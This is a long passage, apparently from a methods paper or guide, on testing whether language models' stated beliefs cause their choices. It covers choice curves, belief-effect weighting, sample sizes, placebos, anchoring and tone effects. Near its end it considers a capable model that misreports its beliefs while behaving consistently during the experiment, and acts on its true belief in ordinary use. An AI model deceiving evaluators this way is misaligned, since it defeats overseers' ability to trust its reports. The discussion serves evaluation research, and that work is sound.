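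Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found a close link between models' beliefs and choices without this step. They used 14 language models as the only traders in simulated stock markets. In each round, a trader gave its reasoning, a share price forecast and its orders in a single response. Forecasts and trades matched much more closely than they do among human retail investors, whose expectations have a surprisingly weak link to their portfolios. But the same price history informed both the forecast and the orders, and the trader wrote both in the same response, so the close match does not show how much a trader would have bought if only its forecast had been different.

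### What the untreated choice curve predicts

A yes-or-no choice can change by much more than the belief behind it, so a belief effect of 1.5 is not necessarily an overreaction. Vilfort and Zhang describe a decision-maker who acts whenever the expected benefit exceeds some threshold. A small rise in belief reverses the decision only if it pushes the expected benefit past that threshold. The belief effect therefore depends on how many cases have a threshold between their lower and higher beliefs.

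Researchers can judge whether 1.5 is too large by using the choice curve from untreated runs, which have no added text. Suppose that missing a case and ordering an unnecessary test are equally bad, so the threshold is 50 percent. In untreated runs, the model orders the test 5 percent of the time when its stated risk is below 50 percent and 85 percent of the time when it is above. The table divides the 100 invented patients into four groups of 25.

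| Group | Stated risk, low signal | Stated risk, high signal | Tests predicted, low signal | Tests predicted, high signal | Tests observed, high signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55 | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 25% | 45% | 55% |

After the low signal, the model behaves exactly as the curve predicts. After the high signal, the curve predicts tests in 45 percent of runs, but the model orders them in 55 percent. The predicted belief effect is 0.20 / 0.20, or 1.0. The remaining 10 percentage points of the observed rise are unexplained.

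Researchers must apply the curve to each case and then average the predictions. If they applied it to the average beliefs, they would predict tests in 5 percent of runs at a risk of 0.30, and in almost anything between 5 and 85 percent at 0.50, which is exactly on the threshold. Neither prediction describes these patients, because only group C crosses the threshold. Working case by case also shows that the unexplained 10 points all come from group B, where the model orders far more tests than it does for untreated patients with the same stated risk. The wording of the signal may have affected those choices directly, but checking this would require separate experiments.

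The curve is a benchmark, and agreement with it does not prove that beliefs drive choices. Because it compares different patients, it shows only a correlation between stated risk and testing. A model that tests every diabetic and also states higher risks for diabetics would produce a steep curve even if its stated risk had no influence on its test orders. A signal could also raise stated risks and test orders separately, by amounts that happen to match the curve.

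Noise can also make the curve too flat. Suppose patients' average stated risks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a single report adds noise with the same standard deviation. Half the variance is then noise, and a straight line fitted to single reports will be half as steep as it should be. Researchers would predict too small a change in choices and wrongly conclude that part of the observed change was unexplained. Averaging 20 reports per patient reduces the noise variance from 100 to 5, which raises the slope to 100/105, or about 95 percent, of its correct value.

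The untreated cases must also cover the range of beliefs that the signals produce. The sample protocol selects patients with untreated risks between 15 and 50 percent, but a high signal could raise some of them to 60 or 70 percent. Researchers should therefore estimate the curve from a wider set of untreated patients, including some whose risk is already high.

A further test is to change the payoffs and see whether the curve moves as it should. Smolin and Wilder used one formula for decisions with different thresholds:

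logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(belief) − logit(threshold)]

The choice depends on the distance between the belief and the threshold. With invented values of α = 0 and β = 4, a patient with a stated risk of 40 percent would get the test in about 17 percent of runs at a threshold of 50 percent, and in about 76 percent at a threshold of 33.3 percent.

In the four-group example, making a missed case twice as bad as an unnecessary test lowers the threshold to 33.3 percent, so groups B and C now both cross it. If the rest of the curve keeps its shape, the share of runs that order the test should rise from 25 to 65 percent, a belief effect of 2.0 from the same change in beliefs. A signal that only made the model more cautious would probably not match both predictions.

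### Three checks on the size of the change

A change in choices is "a coherent amount" if it agrees with the choice curve, if different facts that move the same belief have equal belief effects, and if stronger signals produce larger changes. The observed rise in the example differs from the curve by 10 points. The other two checks help show whether the mismatch comes from the signal or the curve.

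Suppose researchers replace the clinic's survey with the fact that a close relative of the patient has kidney disease. This raises stated risks by the same amounts in the same four groups, but the share of runs that order the test rises only from 25 to 45 percent. The belief effect is therefore 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the survey. If both facts affected the choice only through the stated risk, the two effects should be equal, apart from sampling error. At least one fact must also affect the choice in another way. It is more likely to be the survey, because the family history result matches the choice curve. Economists call this comparison an overidentification test.

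The comparison has to use similar changes in the same cases. Two facts could each raise the model's average risk estimate by 20 points, one by moving some patients' estimates across the threshold and the other by raising estimates that were already well above it. Their belief effects would differ even if the model acted perfectly on its beliefs. Vilfort and Zhang recommend calculating the effect separately for each pair of groups before averaging, because a single regression with several kinds of information is hard to interpret.

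The facts should also differ in tone, or they may share the same side effect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared pairs of negative and positive beliefs, such as being worthless or worthy, although it changed beliefs by training instead of adding a fact to the prompt. Believing it was worthless made Gemma-4-E4B state a need of its own less often, by 6.9 percentage points. The other two negative beliefs reduced this by only 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the behaviour seems to have depended on the particular belief. Confidence and giving up on hard problems changed with any negative belief. Researchers who had tested only one pair could have mistaken that general effect of tone for the effect of a specific belief.

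Stronger evidence should change beliefs more, and choices should change more as a result. Haaland and colleagues explain that economists often look for larger effects among people who received a larger information shock because their prior beliefs were further from the facts. This pattern suggests that the information changed beliefs rather than only drawing attention to the subject. With a model, researchers can pair every patient with each of several signals, such as 4, 8, 14 and 20 cases of disease out of 40.

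For a single patient, the choice may still change all at once. If the stated risk for a patient in group C rises from 0.30 to 0.38, 0.47 and 0.55 with these signals, the model should mostly decline the test until the last signal. The gradual response appears in the average over patients, who cross the threshold at different points. If test orders jump as soon as the prompt mentions kidney disease and then stay flat while stated risks keep rising, the mention itself is probably driving the choice.

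### What each pattern of results means

Choices can also change without beliefs, or beliefs without choices. The table gives the most likely reading of each result.

| Stated beliefs | Choices | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Move by about the predicted amount | The result fits a belief that drives the choice |
| Move | Move much more than predicted | The information probably affects the choice by another route as well |
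| Move, and many cases cross the threshold | Barely move | The stated belief does not drive this choice, or the model uses a different threshold |
| Move, but few cases cross the threshold | Barely move | The experiment cannot tell, and needs different payoffs |
| Barely move | Move | The information affects the choice directly, or the question measured the wrong belief |
| Barely move | Barely move | The signal was too weak to test anything |

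If every patient were in group D, the belief effect would be zero, as it should be, because testing is the better option at both 0.60 and 0.80. If researchers stated that an unnecessary test is 2.3 times as bad as a missed case, the threshold for testing would be about 0.70, and the same signal should change the decision.

When many cases cross the threshold, a lack of change is informative only if the estimate is precise. In the example, the curve predicts a rise of 20 points. A result of 2 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8 would count strongly against the stated belief. With an interval from −20 to 24, the same result would be compatible with both no effect and the full predicted effect.

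An experiment with people shows that a change in belief can affect some choices but not others. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers, who employ staff such as tax clerks. They showed randomly chosen respondents expert estimates of how many tasks computers could already perform, which ranged from 57 percent for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks. These respondents had underestimated the figures and revised their beliefs upwards. Their hiring plans and job advertisements did not change, but they expected higher revenue and profits, and more of them planned to train their staff.

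If Brüll and colleagues had asked only about hiring, they might have concluded that beliefs about automation had no practical effect. The advisers apparently expected automation to help their staff serve more clients, so a higher estimate of automation gave them little reason to employ fewer people. An experiment on a model can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating the payoffs.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the opposite pattern, in which choices change without a matching change in beliefs. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in the model's reasoning, they forced it to pick a move, and for some decisions they also asked it about the state of the grid. Changes in the model's answers did not consistently explain changes in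 its preferred move. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it had correctly reported that the way was blocked.

The wall cases look like real failures to act on a belief. The finding about changes of move is weaker evidence, because a model that can see the whole grid may change its move after working out a better route, without learning anything new about where the walls are. An information experiment needs a question about the fact the choice depends on.

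### Cases that update more count for more

The average change in choice divided by the average change in belief can differ from the average effect of belief on choice. Suppose the stated belief rises by 0.30 in half the cases, where the effect of belief on choice is 0.5, and by 0.10 in the other half, where the effect is 2.0. The choice share then rises by 0.15 in the first half (0.30 × 0.5) and by 0.20 in the second (0.10 × 2.0). The average change is 0.175 in choice and 0.20 in belief, so the ratio is 0.875. The average effect is (0.5 + 2.0) / 2, or 1.25.

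The two figures differ because the ratio weights each case by how much its belief moved. Cases that moved by 0.30 receive three times the weight of those that moved by 0.10:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.875

Vilfort and Zhang (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2025) derive the general version of this result. Two-stage least squares averages the effects of individuals' beliefs on their choices, weighting each person by how much the information changed their belief. Someone who ignored the information gets no weight. The average correctly describes how choices responded to the belief changes that this information produced, but it can be misleading about the typical case or about different information that changes other people's beliefs.

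The economist Dylan Balla-Elliott, whose parallel work Vilfort and Zhang discuss, estimated the equally weighted average instead. He reanalysed six published experiments on people.

| Belief and outcome | Standard estimate | Equally weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in different fields, and choice of college major | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| House prices, and investment decisions | 1.15 | 1.80 |
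| The gender wage gap, and support for equality policies | 0.096 | 0.16 |
| Recession risk, and perceived risk of losing one's own job | 0.755 | 0.882 |
| Economic growth, and firms' employment decisions | 0.466 | 1.787 |
| Other people's protest plans, and willingness to protest | 0.68 | 0.18 |

In five of the six studies, the equally weighted estimate was larger, and in two it was more than double. Balla-Elliott's explanation is that people for whom a belief matters have already tried to get it right, so they hold it firmly. New information changes their belief little, but any change strongly affects what they do. But in the recession study, the difference between the estimates is much smaller than their standard errors, and both estimates in the protest study are imprecise.

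His method, called local least squares, compares people who have the same learning rate and would hold the same belief after any given signal. Among these people, beliefs differ only because of the random assignment. He estimates the effect of beliefs on choices within each group and then averages over people. If the control group receives no information, researchers have to infer how much its members would have learned from it.

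A language model removes that difficulty because, as Anesti and colleagues note, researchers can observe a simulated respondent in every treatment state. They can therefore give every patient equal weight.

Researchers should not divide the change in test orders by the change in stated risk for each patient, because both measurements are too noisy. With 20 runs per signal, the standard error is about 3 points for the change in one patient's stated risk and up to 16 points for the change in the share of test orders. If the true change in belief is 5 points, the measured change could easily be 1 point, making the ratio five times too large, or slightly negative, reversing its sign.

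A safer method is to sort patients into a few groups by how much their beliefs moved, calculate one ratio for each group, and average the ratios, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Researchers should use half the runs to form the groups and the other half to calculate the ratios. Otherwise, the high-movement group would include patients whose beliefs appeared to move a lot by chance, and its ratio would be too small. In the example with two kinds of case, this method would recover effects of 0.5 and 2.0 and an average of 1.25. Researchers can't measure the effect of beliefs on choices for patients whose beliefs hardly moved, so they should report how many there were.

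We don't know whether models resemble people in this respect. Models don't prepare for important decisions by gathering information in advance, so Balla-Elliott's explanation may not apply to them. But their beliefs may still move least in cases with detailed evidence, and those cases may also be closer to the threshold than others, or further from it. Reporting both averages would show whether the weighting matters.

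### When one signal moves beliefs in both directions

Weights can even be negative in experiments with a passive control group, because the same signal can raise some beliefs and lower others. For example, a forecast of 50 percent raises a belief that started at 30 percent and lowers one that started at 70. Suppose a signal raises the stated belief by 0.10 in half the cases, where the belief effect is 1, and lowers it by 0.08 in the other half, where the effect is 2. Choices rise by 0.10 in the first half and fall by 0.16 in the second. On average, beliefs rise by 0.01 and choices fall by 0.03, so the ratio of the change in choices to the change in beliefs is −3, even though a higher belief makes the action more likely in every case.

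The solution is to reverse the sign of both changes in cases whose prior is above the signal. The average changes are then 0.09 for beliefs and 0.13 for choices, giving a ratio of about 1.44, between the two true effects. In a regression, researchers do this by multiplying the treatment indicator (1 for treated people and 0 for others) by the sign of the gap (signal minus prior) or by the gap itself. Vilfort and Zhang show that both versions give positive weights as long as people update towards the signal. Using the full gap puts extra weight on people furthest from the signal, but it may be more precise.

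Two other common regressions add the treatment indicator as a separate variable, alongside either the gap or the prior. They can give some people negative weights when people with high priors learn at a different rate from people with low ones. In a simulation with 10,000 people, Vilfort and Zhang found that these regressions gave negative weights to 14 percent of them. The estimated effect was 0.039, compared with 0.077 under the two sound versions.

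The error can also go the other way. Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed an experiment that told firms about a forecast of 4 percent economic growth. The sound regressions gave estimates for prices, employment and advertising budgets that were between one-third and two-thirds the size of those from the other regressions. The effect on advertising was no longer statistically significant. They caution that the forecast may also have changed how uncertain firms were, so negative weights may not explain the whole difference.

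Comparing a high signal with a low one avoids the problem if both are equally credible, because the high signal should leave every belief higher than the low one would. With a model, researchers can check this for each patient. With 20 runs, a few patients will show a slightly lower belief after the high signal by chance, and researchers should keep them in the analysis. Many large reversals would suggest that the model treats one of the signals as less credible.

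Another advantage of yes-or-no facts is that a single probability fully describes a belief about them, such as whether a patient has a disease. A belief about next year's inflation includes an expected value and a degree of uncertainty, and a signal may change both. If a forecast raises expected inflation and makes the model more certain, dividing the change in choices by the change in expected inflation would attribute the whole effect to the higher expectation.

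### How many cases and how many runs

Researchers with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more cases before they spend it on more runs of each case. For the average change in choices, the squared standard error is approximately

(variance between cases + variance from repeated runs / runs per signal) / number of cases

More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets. In the screening example, the share of test orders rises by 0, 40, 80 and 0 percentage points in the four groups, so the standard deviation of the change across patients is about 33 points. The table shows four ways to allocate 4,000 choice runs, half with each signal, assuming the largest possible variation between runs.

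| Patients | Runs per patient and signal | Standard error of the average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.6 points for that patient, unknown for others |
| 10 | 200 | 10.6 points |
| 100 | 20 | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.9 points |

The last design gives the most precise average, but two runs are too few to estimate a patient's stated risk well or to place the patient on the choice curve. About 20 runs for each of several hundred patients is a reasonable compromise if the budget allows it. With 100 patients, the example's belief effect of 1.5 would have a standard error of about 0.18, which is 3.7 points divided by the 20-point change in belief. If the signal had moved beliefs by only 2 points, the standard error would be about 1.8, making the estimate nearly useless.

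The 10 unexplained points are easier to detect than it appears from these figures. The gap between the observed and predicted change varies less between patients than the change itself, because the curve already accounts for which patients cross the threshold. With 100 patients, the average gap in the example would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, not counting error in the curve. Researchers can include that error by re-estimating the curve each time they resample the data.

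Researchers must resample whole patients, because runs of the same patient share a profile and are not independent evidence about patients in general. To calculate a confidence interval, they draw 100 patients at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all of each patient's runs from every version of the prompt. They then recalculate the belief effect, repeat the process a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Treating 4,000 runs of 100 patients as independent observations would make the interval much too narrow.

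Answers that follow the same discussion are also correlated. If the discussion explains half the variation, as it typically did for Smolin and Wilder, five answers after one discussion provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent answers. For the same budget, starting a new discussion for every run, as in the sample protocol, provides more information than repeating questions after an old one.

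### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have applied the complete design to a language model's own decisions, which would mean randomly assigning facts, recording a stated belief and a separate choice, and estimating the belief's effect on the choice. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It measured models' stated beliefs and behaviour before and after the models debated an issue, faced persuasion, read long texts or did online research. To measure behaviour, it gave models tasks in which each available software tool or action implied a position, and a second model judged which position the choice reflected.

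Both measures changed, often by different amounts. The table gives the percentage that shifted in some of the experiments.

| Model and activity | Stated beliefs that shifted | Behaviour that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

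In persuasive conversations, models' stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing in later rounds. Geng and colleagues conclude that belief and behaviour are related but not interchangeable.

Dividing the second column by the first would not give a belief effect. If a quarter of stated beliefs and a quarter of actions shifted, they could concern entirely different issues. The percentages also count changes between a first and a second measurement, so they may include answers that would have changed anyway when the researchers repeated the question. Many of the "beliefs" were positions on matters such as gun control or moral dilemmas, and a persuasive conversation about these can change the values a model expresses as well as its view of the facts.

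Other studies each cover part of the design. Wang and Liu varied the economic news given to models and measured their expectations, but did not ask for a decision. Ouyang and Sui recorded both forecasts and trades, and made market bubbles smaller or larger by adding instructions that suppressed or encouraged particular trading biases. Those instructions targeted the traders' behaviour as well as their expectations, so they cannot isolate the effect of a forecast. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, which strengthened the internal representation of an answer the model had not selected. This moved the final decision towards that answer significantly more often than chance, but bypassed the step in which a model reads a fact and revises its belief.

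The experiment by Geng and colleagues could estimate a belief effect with fairly modest changes. Researchers could replace the political positions with uncertain facts, such as whether a plastic-bag ban reduced litter in a particular city, and ask the model for a probability. They could then randomly assign reports of a large or small reduction, and give the model a decision whose stated payoffs depend on whether the ban worked.

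## Ruling out direct effects of the text on the choice

In the invented screening example, the high signal raised test orders by 30 percentage points, 10 more than the choice curve predicted. The signal's wording may have caused those extra orders without changing the stated risk, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

This assumption is harder to defend for a language model than for a person. Two weeks after Roth and Wohlfart's respondents read a forecast, they no longer had its text in front of them. A model makes its choice with the full text still in its context window, where every word can affect the answer. Researchers can't solve this by deleting the text before the model chooses, because that would usually delete the belief too.

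The restriction permits some side effects. Vilfort and Zhang point out that it permits an emotional reaction that only affects how the belief forms. A model that overestimates a patient's risk after reading an alarming survey satisfies the restriction as long as its choice follows that estimate. Changes in other beliefs are also permitted if the high and low signals produce the same changes.

### Invented market data

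*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) provides the most striking evidence of a direct effect. Twelve models had to advise a client on whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. They could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted every answer as a commitment and treated declining as correct, since short-term price movements are close to a coin toss. All 40 cases postdated the models' training data.

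| What the model saw | Runs in which it answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
| A full panel of prices and technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Stated probabilities barely moved. Their average distance from 50 percent was 4.7 points with the question alone and 7.7 points with the full panel.

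A second experiment, with 24 market events, replaced genuine data with invented data. In one version, Aggarwal took the technical indicators from an earlier date. In another, the prices and market summary were false too. Models answered in 37.6 percent of runs with the genuine panel, 38.3 percent with false indicators and 36.8 percent when every number was false. With a shorter genuine panel, they answered in 24.5 percent. (Aggarwal sometimes calls this last condition "no panel", but it included prices and two indicators.)

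Three Claude models produced nearly all of the change in these averages, going from 1.4 percent with the short panel to 40.3 percent with either the genuine or the fully invented panel. Four models never answered, although one of them mostly gave unreadable output, and three answered almost every time.

Aggarwal also asked questions that the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, with panels about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. The models declined none of these 864 questions and got only one wrong, so they could read the panels. In another test, the prompt told models to decide, before acting, whether the share price question was knowable. With the full panel, they called it unpredictable 90 percent of the time. Across the runs with and without a panel, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unpredictable. With the full panel, this instruction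 reduced the answer rate from 54.0 to 10.2 percent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6 percent.

Aggarwal concludes that the models can judge what is unknowable but do not use that judgment when deciding whether to answer, and that they answer because the panel looks authoritative.

### What else could explain the pattern

The similar response to true and invented data is weaker evidence than it seems. The invented numbers were plausible and consistent with one another, so a model had no way to detect that they were invented. A model that treated the genuine panel as evidence should have treated the invented one the same way. An authoritative layout was also not enough by itself, because the answer rate fell to 3.5 percent when the panel described a different asset.

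The stated probability may also be the wrong belief to measure. A model that gives a price rise a 52 percent chance could report that figure or decline to answer because the odds are almost even. Its choice should depend on whether it thinks it can predict better than chance. That belief did change in a separate experiment with seven models. When Aggarwal increased the number of indicators from 0 to 7, the models' average rating of their own predictive edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1, and the answer rate rose from 0 to 50 percent.

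The knowability test suggests the opposite, since most models called the outcome unpredictable even when given a full panel. But they gave that judgment and chose an action in the same response, so the judgment may have influenced the action. Telling them to consider whether the outcome was predictable may also have changed their conclusion.

Missing data are also a problem, because models stated a probability only when they chose to answer. They did so in roughly 30 of 480 runs with the question alone and 257 with the full panel, so the two average probabilities describe different sets of runs. The prompt also gave no penalty for a bad answer, and only 7.5 percent of full-panel runs produced a probability at least 15 percentage points from 50 percent. Many of the answers were close to "I don't know", although they scored worse as forecasts than a constant 50 percent would have.

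Aggarwal's results are good evidence that a panel can change a decision while barely changing the forecast. It is less clear whether the panel does this without changing any of the model's beliefs. Researchers could test this by using a separate copy of every run, including those in which the model declines, to ask how predictable the outcome is, and by stating the consequences of a bad answer.

### Facts that work as instructions or hints

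Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may take "the clinic found kidney disease in 20 of 40 patients" as a request to test more. Aggarwal may have seen this effect when the instruction to be thorough made some models answer more often, apparently because they took it as a request to use the data. Survey respondents rarely treat a statistic as an instruction, so survey methods offer no standard control for this.

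Researchers can check for a direct effect by changing the payoffs. If an unnecessary test is nine times as bad as a missed case, testing is worthwhile only above a risk of 90 percent, which no group in the screening example reaches. If the high signal still raises testing by 10 points, it is probably affecting the choice directly. Researchers can also report the same figures for very different patients, such as children, much as Aggarwal showed a panel for another asset. Those figures should not change the stated risk or the choice much.

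A model may also guess which result the researchers want. In experiments on people, this is called an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large it could be by deliberately inducing it with messages that signalled what the researchers hoped to find. Across 11 standard tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the effect appears limited in people and that good design can normally deal with it.

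Even if demand effects are small in human experiments, they may be larger in models, which developers train to be helpful to whoever writes the prompt. Researchers can check by adding "we expect participants to order more tests" to some prompts and "we expect participants to order fewer tests" to others, though this also reveals that the task is a study. If testing differs by only 3 points between the two, a subtler hint in the signal is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap in the main experiment. If it differs by 30, a demand effect could easily explain that gap.

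### Copied numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to shift later estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman described it in people in 1974, and it also occurs in language models. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 estimation questions. The sentence contained a low or high number, and the control text had the same length but a string of X's in place of the number. Low numbers lowered the answers and high numbers raised them in all four small models tested. The shifts were 14 and 20 percent of the range of answer options for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 6 and 2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

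*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven larger models for six well-known human biases and found only anchoring in the human direction. Asking for more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, but the requests changed the amount of reasoning less than intended. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. Telling models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five test questions, but five questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

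A yes-or-no choice has no number to copy, so anchoring mostly distorts the stated belief. If copying accounts for 5 of the 20 points by which the signals moved the stated risk, the belief behind the choice moved by only 15 points, and the belief effect should be 0.30 / 0.15, or 2.0, instead of 1.5. Anchoring is a bigger problem when the choice is itself a number, such as how many test kits to order. The signal could then pull both the belief and the choice towards the same figure, which would look like a causal link between them.

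To test whether a stated belief is just a number copied from the text, researchers can use a placebo that contains the same number as the signal. Roth and Wohlfart used an immigration statistic this way in their survey. When the choice is a quantity, researchers can also ask for it in different units from the signal's, such as a budget in dollars.

### Tone and wording

Models' medical recommendations can change when only the style of the text changes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that changing the language style or the patient's gender, while keeping the clinical content the same, altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, three models assessed 67 patients with aneurysms. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, every model committed to a recommendation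 in every case. When the patient wrote in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases.

Such changes may have causes other than a direct effect of tone. An anxious patient may have different priorities, which can justify a different recommendation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier findings that reassurance from family or friends can push models towards recommending less urgent care. A relative's opinion may be weak evidence about the illness, so the reassurance could change the recommendation by changing the model's belief.

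To separate tone from content, researchers can write both the high and the low signal in a neutral and an alarmed version. If the alarmed versions raise testing by 10 points without changing the stated risk, tone is affecting the choice directly. An active control cannot cancel the extra alarm that a high number may cause. A placebo about an unrelated condition, such as short-sightedness in 20 of 40 patients, would partly check for this. Researchers should not assume they know the direction of the effect, because four of the other five biases that Kraishan tested leaned opposite to the human pattern in every model, although only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable.

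Neutral rewording can also affect choices. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked simulated shoppers about a product, varying the wording of a customer's request for it. They split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two halves, with no real difference between them. In some setups, standard tests still showed a significant difference more than 80 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. The tests assumed that the shoppers were independent, but each paraphrase tended to push many of them in the same direction.

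Helm and Priebe propose a test that calculates the difference in effect between the two messages for each paraphrase. If the messages have the same effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Researchers flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the one they observed. Five paraphrases allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. At least two of them, the observed one and the one with every sign reversed, always match the observed size, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. The five wordings in the sample protocol are therefore too few for this test, and 20 would be better. Helm and Priebe also found that adding paraphrases usually gave more statistical power than repeating the same ones.

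### Changes in perceived payoffs

A fact about how common a disease is can also change what a model assumes about the stakes. In Gui and Toubia's pricing experiment, the model's assumptions about other prices changed with the price it saw. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* also compares the model's purchase decisions with those of about 1,000 real people, for 40 grocery products priced from zero to twice the usual price. As the price increased, the share of simulated customers who would buy rose and then fell, while the share of real people who would buy only fell.

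People probably make similar inferences. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who sees applicants ask for higher wages and assumes the going rate is higher. Economists check for such inferences by asking about other beliefs the information might affect.

In the screening task, the model might infer that kidney disease is more severe at a clinic where half the patients have it, and so treat a missed case as worse than the prompt states. Researchers can ask the model about severity in another copy of the context. They can also run both signals while varying how bad a missed case is relative to an unnecessary test, and plot the choices against stated beliefs. If the two errors are equally bad and the model starts testing at a stated risk of 50 percent after the low signal but 40 percent after the high one, the signal has affected the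 choice through something other than the stated risk.

### Subtracting the placebo effect

A placebo can show how much of the 10-point gap comes from the text. Researchers need to compare a placebo that contains the high number with one that contains the low number, because if adding any survey raises testing by 10 points, the increase occurs after both signals and cancels out. Suppose both placebos leave the stated risk unchanged, but testing is 10 points higher after the one with the high number. Subtracting this from the observed 30-point rise leaves 20 points, so the belief effect is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.0, as the choice curve predicted.

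The subtraction is valid only if the text's direct effect on testing is the same whether or not the belief has changed. The table compares two kinds of direct effect that would produce the same average after the high signal.

| Group | Stated risk | Tests predicted by the curve | Tests observed | If the text adds 10 points in every group | If the text lowers the threshold to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
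| A | 0.25 | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 0.40 | 5% | 45% | 15% | 45% |
| C | 0.55 | 85% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| D | 0.80 | 85% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 0.50 | 45% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A lower threshold matches all four groups, while a uniform increase matches only the average. Lowering the threshold puts Group B's stated risk of 0.40 exactly on it, where the model orders tests at a rate halfway between 5 and 85 percent.

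The placebo could miss this second effect completely. Suppose the placebo lowers the threshold from 50 to 40 percent but leaves the groups' stated risks at 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent. None of these risks is between 40 and 50 percent, so testing does not change. Researchers would subtract nothing and wrongly attribute the whole 30-point rise to belief.

Effects also tend to shrink near 0 and 100 percent. Helm and Priebe model changes in wording as additions to the logit. Under that model, a text that raises testing from 50 to 60 percent would raise it only from 90 to about 93 percent.

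Researchers can reduce both problems by measuring the placebo effect at the beliefs that the high signal produces. They would add the placebos to prompts about other patients for whom the model already states risks near 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80 without any added text, then compare the results group by group. Subtracting the placebo effect adds its sampling error to the estimate. If the standard errors are 3 points for the placebo effect and 3.7 for the main change, the corrected change has a standard error of about √(3² + 3.7²), or 4.8 points.

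### When only the report changes

The opposite failure occurs when the treatment changes what the model reports but not whatever governs its choice. In *The Personality Illusion*, for example, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that telling 12 older models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised the agreeableness they reported on a questionnaire. It had no detectable effect on how often they gave up their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

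In the screening task, a model might repeat the clinic's figure when asked for a risk but base its choice on the patient's age and medical history. The treatment would then change the model's stated belief without changing the risk estimate behind its choice. Because the choice would stay the same, researchers might wrongly conclude that beliefs do not drive it.

Researchers could help tell these cases apart by also asking the model to rate the risk in words, or to estimate how many of 100 similar patients have the disease. If only the original answer changes, the signal has probably affected just that report. If all the answers change but the choice does not, the belief is more likely to have changed without affecting the choice.

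### Why behaviour cannot rule out deliberate misreporting

A capable model could pass all these checks while hiding what it believes. Suppose it believes a patient's risk is 10 percent but reports 40 percent. During the experiment, it works out what someone with a 40 percent belief would do at each cost ratio, and does that. It ignores placebos and responds to stronger signals by the right amounts, but in ordinary use it still acts on its 10 percent belief.

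A new behavioural check would not solve the problem, because the model could answer that prompt too as if it believed 40 percent. An interpretationist might argue that a model that always acts on 40 percent believes 40 percent, but no finite set of prompts can show that the model always does, since it might act differently in situations they don't cover.

Survey researchers use anonymity and randomized response to study people who hide the truth. In one version of randomized response, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" after heads and answers truthfully after tails. If 60 percent say "yes", about 50 points come from heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of all respondents would truthfully say "yes". Nobody else can tell whether a particular person said "yes" because of the coin, which makes honesty safer.

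These methods have worked poorly on models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models denied having certain tendencies, offering anonymity or asking in the third person did not change their answers. Randomized response revealed some information about sycophancy in only one model, through how often it chose the deniable answer. The denials may be mistakes rather than lies. A model also has no obvious reason to answer differently when it is anonymous. Researchers need evidence about how a model produced a report to tell whether the report is honest or strategic.

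## Testing whether reasoning and internal activations carry the effect

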